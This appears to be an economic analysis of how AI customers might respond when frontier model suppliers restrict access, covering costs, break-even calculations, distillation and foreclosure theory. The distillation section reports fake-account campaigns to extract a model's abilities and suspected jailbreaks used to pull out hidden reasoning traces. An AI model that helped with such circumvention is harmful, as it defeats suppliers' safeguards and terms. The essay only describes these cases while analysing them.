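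Moonshot's successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out in October, three points below Opus 5.5. The gap is much wider on some kinds of work. On ProgramBench, in which a model must recreate whole programs, Kimi scored 31.5 against 65.0 for the closed model in the comparison, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Prices per token can also mislead, because some models write more than others. Kimi produced 150 million output tokens on the index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, and cost $2.11 per task (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Open models can still be much cheaper for finished work. Gryc (2026), in *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling*, reported in July that Claude Fable 5 cost nearly three times as much per completed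 task as its OpenAI and open-weight competitors.

Running Kimi K3 privately would cost roughly $0.3 million to $0.6 million a year in server rent. The model has 2.78 trillion parameters, which fill about 1.4 terabytes even when each is compressed to four bits. Nvidia's H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs at least 18 chips, or in practice three eight-chip servers. The estimate uses a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour per chip, which Denain and Wu (2026) assumed for a similar chip in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. A customer that sends nine tokens for each one it gets back would pay Moonshot $2.80 per million tokens, so renting servers would start to save it money somewhere between 110 and 225 billion tokens a year, before counting the engineers who keep them running.

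Smaller models need far less hardware. Patience (2026) noted in *Edition 15* that Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. That might serve a small team but not a product with many users. Rob Gregory, security chief of the consultancy Optiv, described the tradeoff to Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, as "trading control for responsibility". The customer takes over the security, updates and repairs that its supplier used to handle.

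### Post-training an open-weight model

A customer with its own copy of a model can post-train it, given suitable training tasks, chips for some weeks or months, and a team that knows how. Cursor did this for some of its Composer coding models.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much post-training can add. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with far more post-training across hundreds of fields. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, it scored 61.2%, against about 56% for K3. Most customers would do less well, because Moonshot is a specialist developer that had pretrained the base model itself, but they also need improvement in fewer fields.

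Moonshot did not give the cost. For illustration, renting 1,000 chips for 60 days would cost $2.2 million to $4.3 million at the rents above. Teams spend most of their computing budget on experiments rather than the final run. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took between 10% and 23% of research computing at three developers. If the same shares held for post-training, the yearly computing bill would be about $10 million to $45 million. Salaries and the machines that serve the finished model could bring the cost of a large programme to more than $100 million.

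### Merging with a model developer

A merger immediately gives the customer a trained team and a working model, which take time to build even with enough money. Few customers could buy a leading AI developer. In October 2026, Patience wrote, some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion, so the customer is much more likely to be the company bought. A sale can also cause the loss of access that the customer feared, as Cursor's sale to SpaceX did.

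Many large companies can afford to buy a smaller developer, but the new owner has to cover its losses. Epoch AI took figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their stock-market filings. MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025 and had revenue of $53 million. Z.ai spent $312 million in six months and had revenue of $27 million. At those rates, covering the losses would have cost an owner about $350 million a year for MiniMax and $570 million for Z.ai, on top of the purchase price.

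A merger involves a developer that already exists, so it adds a developer to the frontier only if the buyer's money brings up a company that would otherwise have stayed behind.

### Pretraining a model

A customer that pretrains its own model chooses the training data and no longer depends on other companies to publish open models. But it needs thousands of chips and engineers who have done the work before. Spending by MiniMax and Z.ai shows roughly what this costs at a scale well below the frontier. Denain and Wu reported that MiniMax used $141 million of research computing over a year and Z.ai used $216 million. Their estimates imply that each company spent only about $30 million on the final runs for all the models it released. A customer that budgets for the final run alone would need four to eight times as much, before paying any salaries.

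Followers may be able to skip some of the experiments, because they can see which ideas worked for the leaders or train on the leaders' outputs. MiniMax fits this explanation because it used a larger share of its computing on final runs than OpenAI did, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu considered three companies too few to draw a firm conclusion. A customer that has lost access would find this shortcut harder to use.

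Most customers would get little for the money if they pretrained their own model. It would probably be weaker than the best model they could download for free, and it would arrive later. Pretraining makes more sense for a company with unusual data, or for one that isn't allowed to use Chinese models and finds American open models too weak.

### Competing at the frontier

Building frontier models costs far more than a single training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to July 2026 to show that the most expensive run so far cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, or hundreds of millions of dollars. Many companies could afford one such run. But OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and only about $500 million of that went to final training runs.

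Spending has since grown quickly. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for the computing used to develop models. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that goes on serving customers, which a company building only for itself would largely avoid. The growth rate is the harder problem. If research spending quadrupled each year like the total, a newcomer that took two years to catch up would have to match a budget 16 times the one it had planned for.

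Computing hardware is also hard to get. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips, and that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million in late 2025. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing, according to a report on its stock-market filing (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

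Developers borrow much of this money. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI later traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan. The lenders were counting on future model sales. A customer that built a model only for its own use would have no such sales and would have to borrow against its existing business.

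### A break-even rule

A customer can compare these options by estimating what each one brings in over a year:

gain = payments saved + outside sales + (chance of losing access × loss avoided) − yearly cost

Payments saved are what the customer no longer pays its supplier. Outside sales are what it earns by selling its model to others. The loss avoided is the damage from a cut-off that the option would prevent.

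The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. They describe a large customer with either a 2% or a 20% chance of losing access within the year.

| Option | Payments saved | Outside sales | Loss avoided | Yearly cost | Gain at 2% | Gain at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 0 | 0 | 1,700 | 20 | 14 | 320 |
| Post-training | 400 | 0 | 1,400 | 200 | 228 | 480 |
| Frontier build | 700 | 0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | −4,264 | −3,940 |
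| Frontier build that also sells its model | 700 | 4,000 | 1,800 | 5,000 | −264 | 60 |

For routing at 20%, the calculation is 0.20 × 1,700 − 20 = 320. The cost estimate for the frontier build is on the low side, since Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, not counting researchers' pay.

A tenfold rise in the risk increases the value of every option, by 306 for routing, 252 for post-training and 324 for the frontier build. That increase is far too little to justify the frontier build without outside sales. With outside sales of 4,000, the build is only 300 short of covering its cost even with no risk of losing access, and its net value turns positive when the chance of losing access passes about 17%. So a restriction can lead a firm to build if it was already close to building for other reasons.

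Even then, post-training is a better choice for the customer than building a frontier model, because it gains $480 million and the build gains $60 million. To beat post-training, the build would need outside sales of $4,492 million when the risk is 2% and $4,420 million when it is 20%. The restriction therefore changes the decision only for firms whose expected sales fall between those two numbers. A firm that expects to sell more than $4 billion of model access a year is already planning to be a model developer.

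### Varying the figures

Small errors in the estimates of build cost and outside sales affect the decision more than the risk of losing access does. If the frontier build costs 5,500 instead of 5,000, the chance of losing access has to reach 44% before the build with outside sales breaks even. If outside sales come to 4,300 instead of 4,000, the build breaks even with no risk of losing access. Nobody can forecast the cost or sales of a frontier programme to within 10%, so a firm's optimism about its own model will usually decide whether it builds.

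Building can be a net loss even if a cut-off would do much more damage. If the damage were ten times as large, routing would avoid a loss of 17,000 and the frontier build a loss of 18,000. At a 20% risk and without outside sales, the build would still lose 700, while routing would gain 3,380.

The result changes if the cheaper options stop working. This could happen to a customer whose suppliers all compete with it and would all refuse to serve it, and whose users would leave for any product with a stronger model. Routing would then avoid none of the loss, post-training would avoid perhaps $4 billion, and building a frontier model would avoid $18 billion. Building becomes a better choice than post-training once the chance of losing access passes about 32%, even with no outside sales. This is the best case for the claim that restricting access pushes customers to build rival models, but it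 requires a customer with about $18 billion a year at stake, which very few firms have, and a risk well above what most customers have reason to expect.

### Combined options, delay and bargaining

The rule treats the options as if the customer could choose only one. In practice they overlap, so having one reduces the value of adding another. Suppose post-training and routing together avoid a loss of 1,800, again an invented figure, and routing accounts for only 400 of that for a customer that already post-trains. At a 2% risk, adding routing is not worth its cost of 20, but above 5% it is. If a new restriction raised the risk past that point, this customer would sign a second supplier.

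Larger projects are less attractive because they take longer to protect the customer. Routing can be ready within weeks, but a frontier build gives no protection until the model works. If the build took two years at 5,000 a year, the customer would have spent 10,000 before it began to gain 60 a year. The loss also depends on how long the cut-off lasts. The Fable 5 interruption lasted 19 days, and a customer should use a full year's loss in the rule only if it expects to be shut out for a year.

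An option can also be valuable if the customer never uses it, because a believable threat to leave improves its terms. In the case of the frontier build with outside sales at a 20% risk, ignoring the cheaper options, the customer would gain 60 by building, so it should accept any discount larger than that to stay. The supplier would lose 700 in payments, or 280 in profit at the 40% gross margin that Epoch AI's figures give Anthropic for 2025. Any discount between 60 and 280 leaves both better off than if the customer built. A believable threat may therefore lead to a cheaper contract rather than a new developer.

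A threat works only if the customer would carry it out. A supplier can work out that a customer facing a loss of 3,940 will not build, so it has no reason to offer better terms in response to a bluff. For most customers, moving to a rival supplier is a much more convincing threat, and it doesn't require hiring researchers. To threaten convincingly to build, a customer has to spend money on a research team and reserved chips, which is worthwhile only if the better terms are worth more than that spending.

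Some customers are large enough to have bargaining power. Patience, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that two customers provided around a fifth of Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $1.6 billion each on average. Losing either would hurt Anthropic, though less while chips are scarce, because it could sell the freed capacity to someone else. Smaller customers benefit from alternatives too. Patience argued that open-weight models can limit what closed suppliers charge without winning market share, since every buyer can cite them as an alternative.

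## Frontier models as tools for building other models

A company that trains its own model now uses other AI models throughout the work, and the best of them usually belong to the companies it hopes to compete with. Losing access gives a customer more reason to build its own model but also slows that work. After Anthropic cut off xAI, an xAI co-founder told staff in a memo that productivity would suffer but that the company would have more reason to develop its own coding tools. Which effect is larger depends on how much the tools help and what the customer can use instead.

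### What the tools do

Frontier models help developers build other models mostly by working on code. Developers need software to prepare the data, spread training over thousands of chips and test the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the output of the company's researchers' coding agents by type of work. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, but high-level planning still made up a tiny share. Across the research staff, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour.

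Agents also find faults in experiments. OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. This help is probably even more useful to a company new to building models, because it has few experienced engineers to ask.

Agents can start experiments, monitor them and analyse the results. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company's computing capacity had also grown, so the record was not due to agents alone.

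A strong model can also produce training data. It can write practice problems, example answers and the tests that check those answers, or grade another model's attempts.

### Three measurements of the help

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1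 to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it. On a simple reading, AI help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Outsiders cannot check that share, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it might speed up other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic gave much the same reason for limiting Fable 5's help with frontier model development.

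In its second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed about 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users, which a newcomer must also build.

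*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in the progress of its models. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing and organisational investment.

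These results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI counted finished tasks, while METR and DeepMind tracked how fast the models improved, and finishing tasks faster need not speed up that improvement. If agents instantly did half of a researcher's work, the researcher's output could at most double, because the other half would take as long as before. OpenAI expected the work that agents do worst to become the bottleneck. Its figure also covers only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents.

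The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is harder to explain, since both used an index of capabilities. Their tools may have differed in quality, as some Google employees reportedly thought the company's own models were worse at coding than Claude. DeepMind's position may also have changed since October. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Until DeepMind publishes new measurements, the October ones deserve more weight than one executive's judgement.

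### From faster researchers to faster progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's result to estimate how much more Anthropic's researchers must be getting done. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

A model's capability depends on how much computing goes into training it and on how good the training methods are. AI help mainly improves the methods, so they must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double in speed while computing grows as before. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three times.

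Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and also computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple formula gives the rate of improvement:

progress in methods = √(labour × experiment computing)

If computing for experiments stays unchanged, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She noted that Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

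The formula also gives the effect of losing AI tools. Suppose a customer's tools multiply its researchers' labour by four. If the customer loses them and has no substitute, its methods improve half as fast, and it would need four times as much experiment computing to make up the difference. A company can offset a partial loss this way if it has plenty of chips, but not if it is already short of them.

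Most customers would lose less than Anthropic's figures suggest, for two reasons. First, if experiments are harder to replace with labour than the formula assumes, a newcomer with few chips gains less from good tools and so loses less without them. Second, even a customer with full access to Claude has weaker tools than Anthropic, whose researchers use models that customers cannot buy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), observed that the released models alone could be explained by a single jump at the Mythos generation and an otherwise unchanged pace. The sustained acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

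### The dispute over distillation

To distil a supplier's stronger model, a developer sends it a large number of requests, collects the answers and uses them to post-train its own model. The developer still needs a pretrained model to start from, but distillation saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. A customer that loses access can keep using the answers it has already collected but cannot collect any from the supplier's next model.

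Suppliers of frontier models say that followers use them on a large scale to build other models. Huxiu's *AI大厂，正在互相设防* (2026), a Chinese business article about AI companies guarding against each other, relays a Reuters report on a letter that Anthropic sent to US senators in June 2026. In it, Anthropic wrote that operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had tried to extract Claude's abilities through nearly 25,000 fake accounts. The accounts exchanged 28.8 million messages with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 a day per account, no more than a busy ordinary user exchanges.

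Collecting data on this scale is cheap. Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per answer, the whole set would have cost about $0.7 million at the $25 per million output tokens that Anthropic then charged for its Opus models. By comparison, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent about $30 million on a year's final training runs.

Anthropic's figures show how much the operators asked for but not how much Qwen improved, so they aren't enough to judge how far distillation explains the followers' progress.

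Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who objected to the Fable 5 limits, thought Anthropic's account had too few facts to be fully believable. He wrote in Interconnects that he would have little sympathy for the leading laboratories' push for government action if the Chinese companies were only paying for ordinary answers, even against the terms of service. But he suspected they were also using jailbreaks to obtain reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that suppliers normally hide. He believed that traces are far more useful than finished answers for training a new model.

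Lambert hypothesized that suppliers had not stopped this because reasoning models have a deep tendency to write out their working, and suppressing it completely would make them much less capable. If so, suppliers could protect themselves fully only by selling a worse product. He asked Anthropic to publish enough for others to test the hypothesis. He also builds open models, so he has an interest in how governments respond to distillation.

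Both sides' claims imply that access restrictions work poorly against a determined distiller. Anthropic had already banned distillation, and the operators it accused got round the ban with fake accounts. A large company with a legal department and a reputation to protect is much less likely to use fake accounts, so the restriction most affects customers that follow the rules.

### Builders that limit rival tools themselves

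Meta gave up some of this help without being cut off. On 29 June 2026 The Information reported, based on internal documents, that Meta was limiting its staff's use of Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in building models. According to Huxiu, Meta feared that the tools' output would get into its training data and expose the company to accusations of distillation. The worry extended to the tests Meta uses on its models and the code that supports training.

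OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms partly constrained Meta's choice, because they prohibit using the companies' output to develop competing models. Meta in effect enforced its suppliers' terms on itself. It could do so because it has models of its own, but the decision suggests that it was more concerned about the legal risk than about losing the help.

In April the Los Angeles Times reported that Google had barred most employees from using Claude Code and Codex on security grounds, with exceptions for those who could show a business need. Some DeepMind teams kept using Claude Code, including people working on Gemini. If a frontier developer with its own coding tools still wants a rival's for its most important work, owning a strong model does not fully replace access to the best one.

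### Who slows down and who is only provoked

Losing access hurts a company most when it is trying to catch up, because a small loss of speed can erase most of its speed advantage over the leader. Suppose a follower is one year behind and improves 1.5 times as fast as the leader because it can copy ideas that already work. It gains half a year on the leader every year and catches up in two. The table shows what happens if its tools multiplied labour by four before the cut-off. The multipliers are invented, and the table assumes that progress depends only on methods and that computing power for experiments is fixed.

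| What the follower uses after the cut-off | Labour multiplier | Speed relative to the leader | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tools | 1 | 0.75 | Never |
| An open-weight model | 2.5 | 1.19 | 5.4 |
| Its own, slightly weaker model | 3.5 | 1.40 | 2.5 |
| Another supplier's equal model | 4 | 1.50 | 2 |

A customer with no other strong model has the most reason to build its own, but it also loses the most ability to do so. It can still download an open-weight model, so it need not fall to the first row. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's wide gap on ProgramBench matters, because recreating whole programs is closer to building a training system than short coding tasks are. The customer could offset the drop from 4 to 2.5 by using 1.6 times as much computing for experiments. If it cannot get the chips, the restriction will probably slow it down more than the added motivation speeds it up.

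A customer that can switch to an equally good model loses at most a few weeks of work and has little new reason to build its own. This is true of most customers that use AI for ordinary products, but less true of companies that want to develop frontier models. A company that takes the suppliers' terms as seriously as Meta did cannot turn to OpenAI for help that Anthropic forbids, because OpenAI forbids it too. It would need a supplier's permission or an open-weight model whose licence allows the work.

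When a customer already has a strong model, a restriction mainly leads its staff to use that model and gives its managers a reason to improve it. Something similar happened inside OpenAI in August 2026, when new security rules limited work on its Astra models. In the training work analysed, OpenAI found that the number of chips devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, while use by other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. These figures measure chip use, so they don't show whether the research slowed.

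A company with a strong model of its own may still suffer if it depends on a rival for other work. Google's rationing of Gemini delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects, and Meta told staff to use tokens more sparingly. But such a company has already done most of what a restriction is supposed to push it to do. If it is already at the frontier, its extra effort doesn't add another frontier developer. A restriction can add one only if the company trains its own models, trails the leaders by a modest distance and has the chips to catch up.

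## Why suppliers restrict access and what holds them back

A supplier that restricts access loses sales, so it must expect to gain something in return. Suppliers cite misuse, distillation, scarce chips or broken contracts, but many customers suspect foreclosure, an attempt to weaken a competitor. Economists have argued for decades about when foreclosure is profitable, and their answers help identify which customers should worry about it.

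### The dispute over foreclosure

Economists of the Chicago school argued that a monopoly supplier gains nothing by shutting out its customers, a view best known through the legal scholar Robert Bork. Suppose users will pay up to $100 a month for a coding product. Running the model costs the supplier $10 per user, and turning it into a product costs any firm another $20. If many firms compete to sell such products, the supplier can charge them $80 for access and earn $70 per user. If it shuts them out and sells its own product at $100, it also earns $70. If one customer can turn the model into a product for $15, the supplier earns more by selling to that customer, because it can charge $85 for access and earn $75.

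Salop (2018), in *Invigorating Vertical Merger Enforcement*, criticised the Chicago school for treating foreclosure as illusory, on the view that it only rearranges which suppliers serve which customers. The Chicago argument holds only if the supplier already collects the whole profit through its access fee. No AI supplier can do that, because customers can buy similar models elsewhere.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) points out that a firm can also profit from its rivals' higher costs without driving them out of business. Higher costs make rivals charge more and sell less right away, so the firm does not have to sell at a loss for years first. In the coding example, suppose competition between two suppliers keeps the access fee at $30. Each rival then spends $50 per user and charges $50, and the supplier earns $20 per user whether it sells access or its own product.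 If the supplier stops selling access and its rivals have to pay $45 elsewhere, they cannot charge less than $65 without losing money. The supplier can then also charge $65 and earn $35 per user. It earns nothing from users who stay with its rivals, so cutting off access is profitable if its own product ends up with more than about 57% of users.

Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990) model how foreclosure can happen even when every firm responds sensibly. When a supplier that owns a product stops serving rival product makers, the remaining supplier faces less competition and raises its price. The rivals might respond by merging with that remaining supplier. The first supplier can prevent this by still offering access at a price high enough to hurt them but too low to make a merger worthwhile. It must stick to that price despite the temptation to undercut the other supplier and win back the sales.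 Hart and Tirole (1990) also let independent firms respond by integrating, staying independent or leaving the industry. In both models, a firm that integrates in response joins with an existing supplier, so no new supplier enters the market.

The three largest AI suppliers all sell products that compete with their customers' products. Schutz (2010) found that, in this kind of market, integrated suppliers can keep the price of an input above cost even when their inputs are identical and they compete on price. A supplier that earns access fees from an independent product maker has less reason to compete hard for that firm's users. The other integrated suppliers benefit from this, so they have little reason to undercut its fee. Schutz found that prices above cost are more likely when competition for users is fierce, as it is for coding tools.

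### A buyer's threat to produce for itself

A supplier can't charge as much to customers who could make the input themselves. *The Welfare Effects of Third-Degree Price Discrimination* (Katz 1987) models a monopolist selling to buyers that differ in this ability, such as a large chain of stores and a small local shop. The chain can spread the fixed cost of production over many sales, so the monopolist has to offer it a better price.

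Suppose a large AI customer pays $4 billion a year at the standard price, serving it costs the supplier $2 billion, and an in-house model would cost the customer $3 billion. Small customers together pay $8 billion and cost $4 billion to serve. A 25% discount for the large customer alone keeps it from building and leaves the supplier a profit of $5 billion. If the law required one price for everyone, giving all customers the discount would cut the profit to $3 billion, while keeping the standard price would lose the large customer and leave a profit of $4 billion. The supplier would let the large customer go, and that customer would spend $3 billion on something the supplier could provide for $2 billion. Katz found more generally that price discrimination often harms buyers but can be useful when it prevents this kind of wasteful self-supply.

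A customer's threat to supply itself is not always credible. In *The Welfare Effects of Third Degree Price Discrimination In Intermediate Good Markets*, O'Brien (2002) therefore also considered other sources of bargaining power, including what each side would earn without a deal and how costly each finds concessions.

### When a supplier gives rivals worse service

A supplier can also harm a rival without cutting it off, by giving it slower, less reliable or less capable service. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, worked out when this pays. One supplier sells model access to several product makers and has a competing product of its own. It gives those rivals worse service than its own product when

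α·m·S·[(1 − S) + s] > p·ρ·η / q.

The symbols have these meanings:

- α is the share of a product's quality that depends on the model service, with the rest coming from the product maker's own work.
- m is the supplier's profit margin on its own product.
- S is the market share of the supplier's product, and s is the share of each rival product.
- p is the access fee, a flat amount that each active rival pays.
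- ρ is the probability that a rival enters the market and uses the supplier.
- η measures how easily rivals leave: it is the percentage change in ρ when service quality changes by 1%.
- q is the quality of service that rivals receive, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The left side is what the supplier's product gains from a difference in quality, and the right side is the access revenue at stake when service to rivals gets worse. With α = 0.6, S = 0.3, s = 0.1 and m = 1/(1 − S) ≈ 1.43, the margin that Besanson's demand formula implies, the left side is 0.6 × 1.43 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.206. With p = 0.15, ρ = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the right side is 0.24 if η = 1 and 0.12 if η = 0.5. The supplier therefore discriminates against customers who find it hard to leave but not against those who can leave easily.

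Besanson's algebra is correct, but the condition describes a gap between the service the supplier gives its own product and the service it gives rivals, and it can hold without sabotage. Of the 0.206 on the condition's left side, 0.18 comes from improving the supplier's own product and only 0.026 from worsening a rival's. The supplier also chooses q, the quality of rivals' service, so q should change when η does. If quality costs just enough to make 0.5 the supplier's best choice at η = 0.5, then at η = 1 it would raise rivals' service to about 0.73, against 0.95 for its own product. With market shares unchanged, the gap shrinks from 0.45 to 0.22 and closes only when η reaches about 1.6, so easier exit protects customers gradually.

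The flat fee probably makes discrimination look more attractive than it is. Real suppliers charge by use, so they lose revenue as soon as a rival's product attracts fewer users, even if the rival never leaves.

Besanson also ranked real suppliers by their incentive to discriminate, with Google and OpenAI at the top. The ranking deserves little weight because Google's reported gap is 0.27, while the formula gives at most 0.16 with the values Besanson assigned to Google. The model also has only one supplier and no customer that builds its own AI model, so it shows what may push customers away but not where they go.

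η depends on the customer's alternatives. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), refusing to serve a rival may fail at present because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have similarly capable coding models, and low-cost Chinese open models are another alternative. Switching is harder for a customer that trains a competing model, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid this in their terms. Anthropic's ban on competing products could in principle also cover a coding tool or a legal application, but a customer that competes only with Anthropic's applications can still switch to OpenAI or Google.

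### Lock-in and openness

Suppliers also decide how easily customers can adapt a model, and making it easier can help customers leave later. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice in a two-period economic model. A developer first sets a high or low fee and a level of openness, meaning how much public information and tooling it provides. A customer then adapts the developer's model for its product and learns how to work with it. In the second period, a new developer offers a competing model at the low fee, and the customer stays or switches.

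Openness makes the first model cheaper to adapt, but it also makes the competing one cheaper to adopt. What the customer has learned pulls the other way, because it lowers the cost of staying. At equal second-period fees the customer stays if

k × Q ≥ openness,

where Q is how much it used the first model and k is how strongly that use lowers its later costs. The developer has three sensible strategies. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee, stays fully open and lets the customer leave. Under Defend, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness enough to retain the customer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee to encourage use, and the customer learns so much that the developer can be fairly open without losing it.

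The table applies their formulas to one of their examples, where the fee is 2.5 or 0.5 per unit of use and openness can range from 0 to 1.5.

| Strength of learning (k) | Best strategy | First fee | Openness | First-period use | Developer's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 7.81 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 7.92 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.14 | 9.00 |

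The developer restricts access most when lock-in is moderate. If the customer's knowledge carries over easily to other models, keeping the customer costs more than it earns. If lock-in is strong, the developer can be open with little risk of losing the customer. Suppliers' encryption of hidden reasoning resembles the Defend strategy, although they may also use it to prevent distillation.

Besanson considered a supplier that serves rivals well until they have invested in its model, then lowers quality until they are barely willing to stay. A customer can guard against this by keeping its work easy to move to another supplier from the start. A supplier can reassure customers by licensing a second company to offer its model, as chipmakers used to do with their chips.

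Xu and colleagues also modeled a merger between the developer and the customer. The merged firm pays no internal fee, so it invests more in adaptation, but in their main case it can no longer use the competing model. In the same illustration, the merger raises the two firms' combined profit only if k is above about 0.12 and benefits users only if k is above about 0.17, so between those values the firms would want to merge although their users would lose. The customer can merge with an existing developer but cannot train its own model. The results also apply only when the competing models are about equally capable, because the developers cannot compete on capability.

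### Stated reasons and suspected ones

A supplier can have both a commercial and a protective reason for the same restriction. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf with less than five days' notice. A spokesperson said Anthropic was prioritising capacity for sustainable partnerships. Two days later, its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", which was then reported to be buying Windsurf. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes the case and adds that Anthropic was also selling a competing product, Claude Code.

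OpenAI never completed the purchase, and Cognition bought Windsurf instead. By November 2025 Windsurf's default model was again based on Claude. The return of access fits Kaplan's explanation better than it fits a wish to eliminate a competing coding tool, because Windsurf still competed with Claude Code. It is weaker evidence about whether limited capacity was a reason, since Anthropic may have obtained more chips in the meantime.

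Each stated reason implies a pattern of restriction that outsiders could look for:

| Stated reason | Pattern to expect if it is the real one | Pattern that would suggest foreclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Limits depend on what a request asks for and loosen as safeguards improve | Competitors lose access for harmless work |
| Distillation | Limits apply to accounts that collect answers in bulk | Competitors with ordinary traffic lose access too |
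| Scarce chips | The supplier's own products also face limits, and all limits end when capacity grows | Only competitors face limits while the supplier's products keep growing |
| Breach of contract | The supplier treats similar breaches alike and lets customers correct them | The supplier enforces its terms only against competitors |

If a supplier restricts a customer's access for breaking a term that forbids competition, the breach is weak evidence of the supplier's motive. The supplier wrote the term, so its reasons for wanting it still need explaining.

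Anthropic's limits on frontier model development are the hardest case to interpret, because the less careful developers it did not want to help are also its competitors. Safety and commercial motives would therefore lead it to restrict the same firms. A better test is whether Anthropic would fully help a competitor whose safeguards matched its own, or accept similar limits on its own research. It would consider both if its motive were safety, and neither if its motive were purely commercial. Anthropic gave its most capable model to Google and Microsoft through Project Glasswing, which is some evidence against foreclosure, although both companies could also help fix software that everyone uses.

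The timing of new products can also raise suspicion. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, citing The Information, Anthropic invited the design companies Figma and Canva to be partners for its tool Claude Design. Shortly before the launch, it added so many features that the tool competed with their own products, and Figma withdrew. Anthropic moved into its customers' market but had not cut off either company's access to Claude, so the episode is not an example of foreclosure.

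Customers can easily mistake cost-cutting for sabotage. Fortune (2026) reported in April that many developers found Claude had become worse at following instructions and handling complex work. The complaints appeared to come after Anthropic lowered the model's default effort to save tokens. A spokesperson said Anthropic had listed the change in its public log. Goldman reported that developers complained about Claude Code itself. This makes foreclosure unlikely, since a supplier trying to harm rival coding tools would protect its own.

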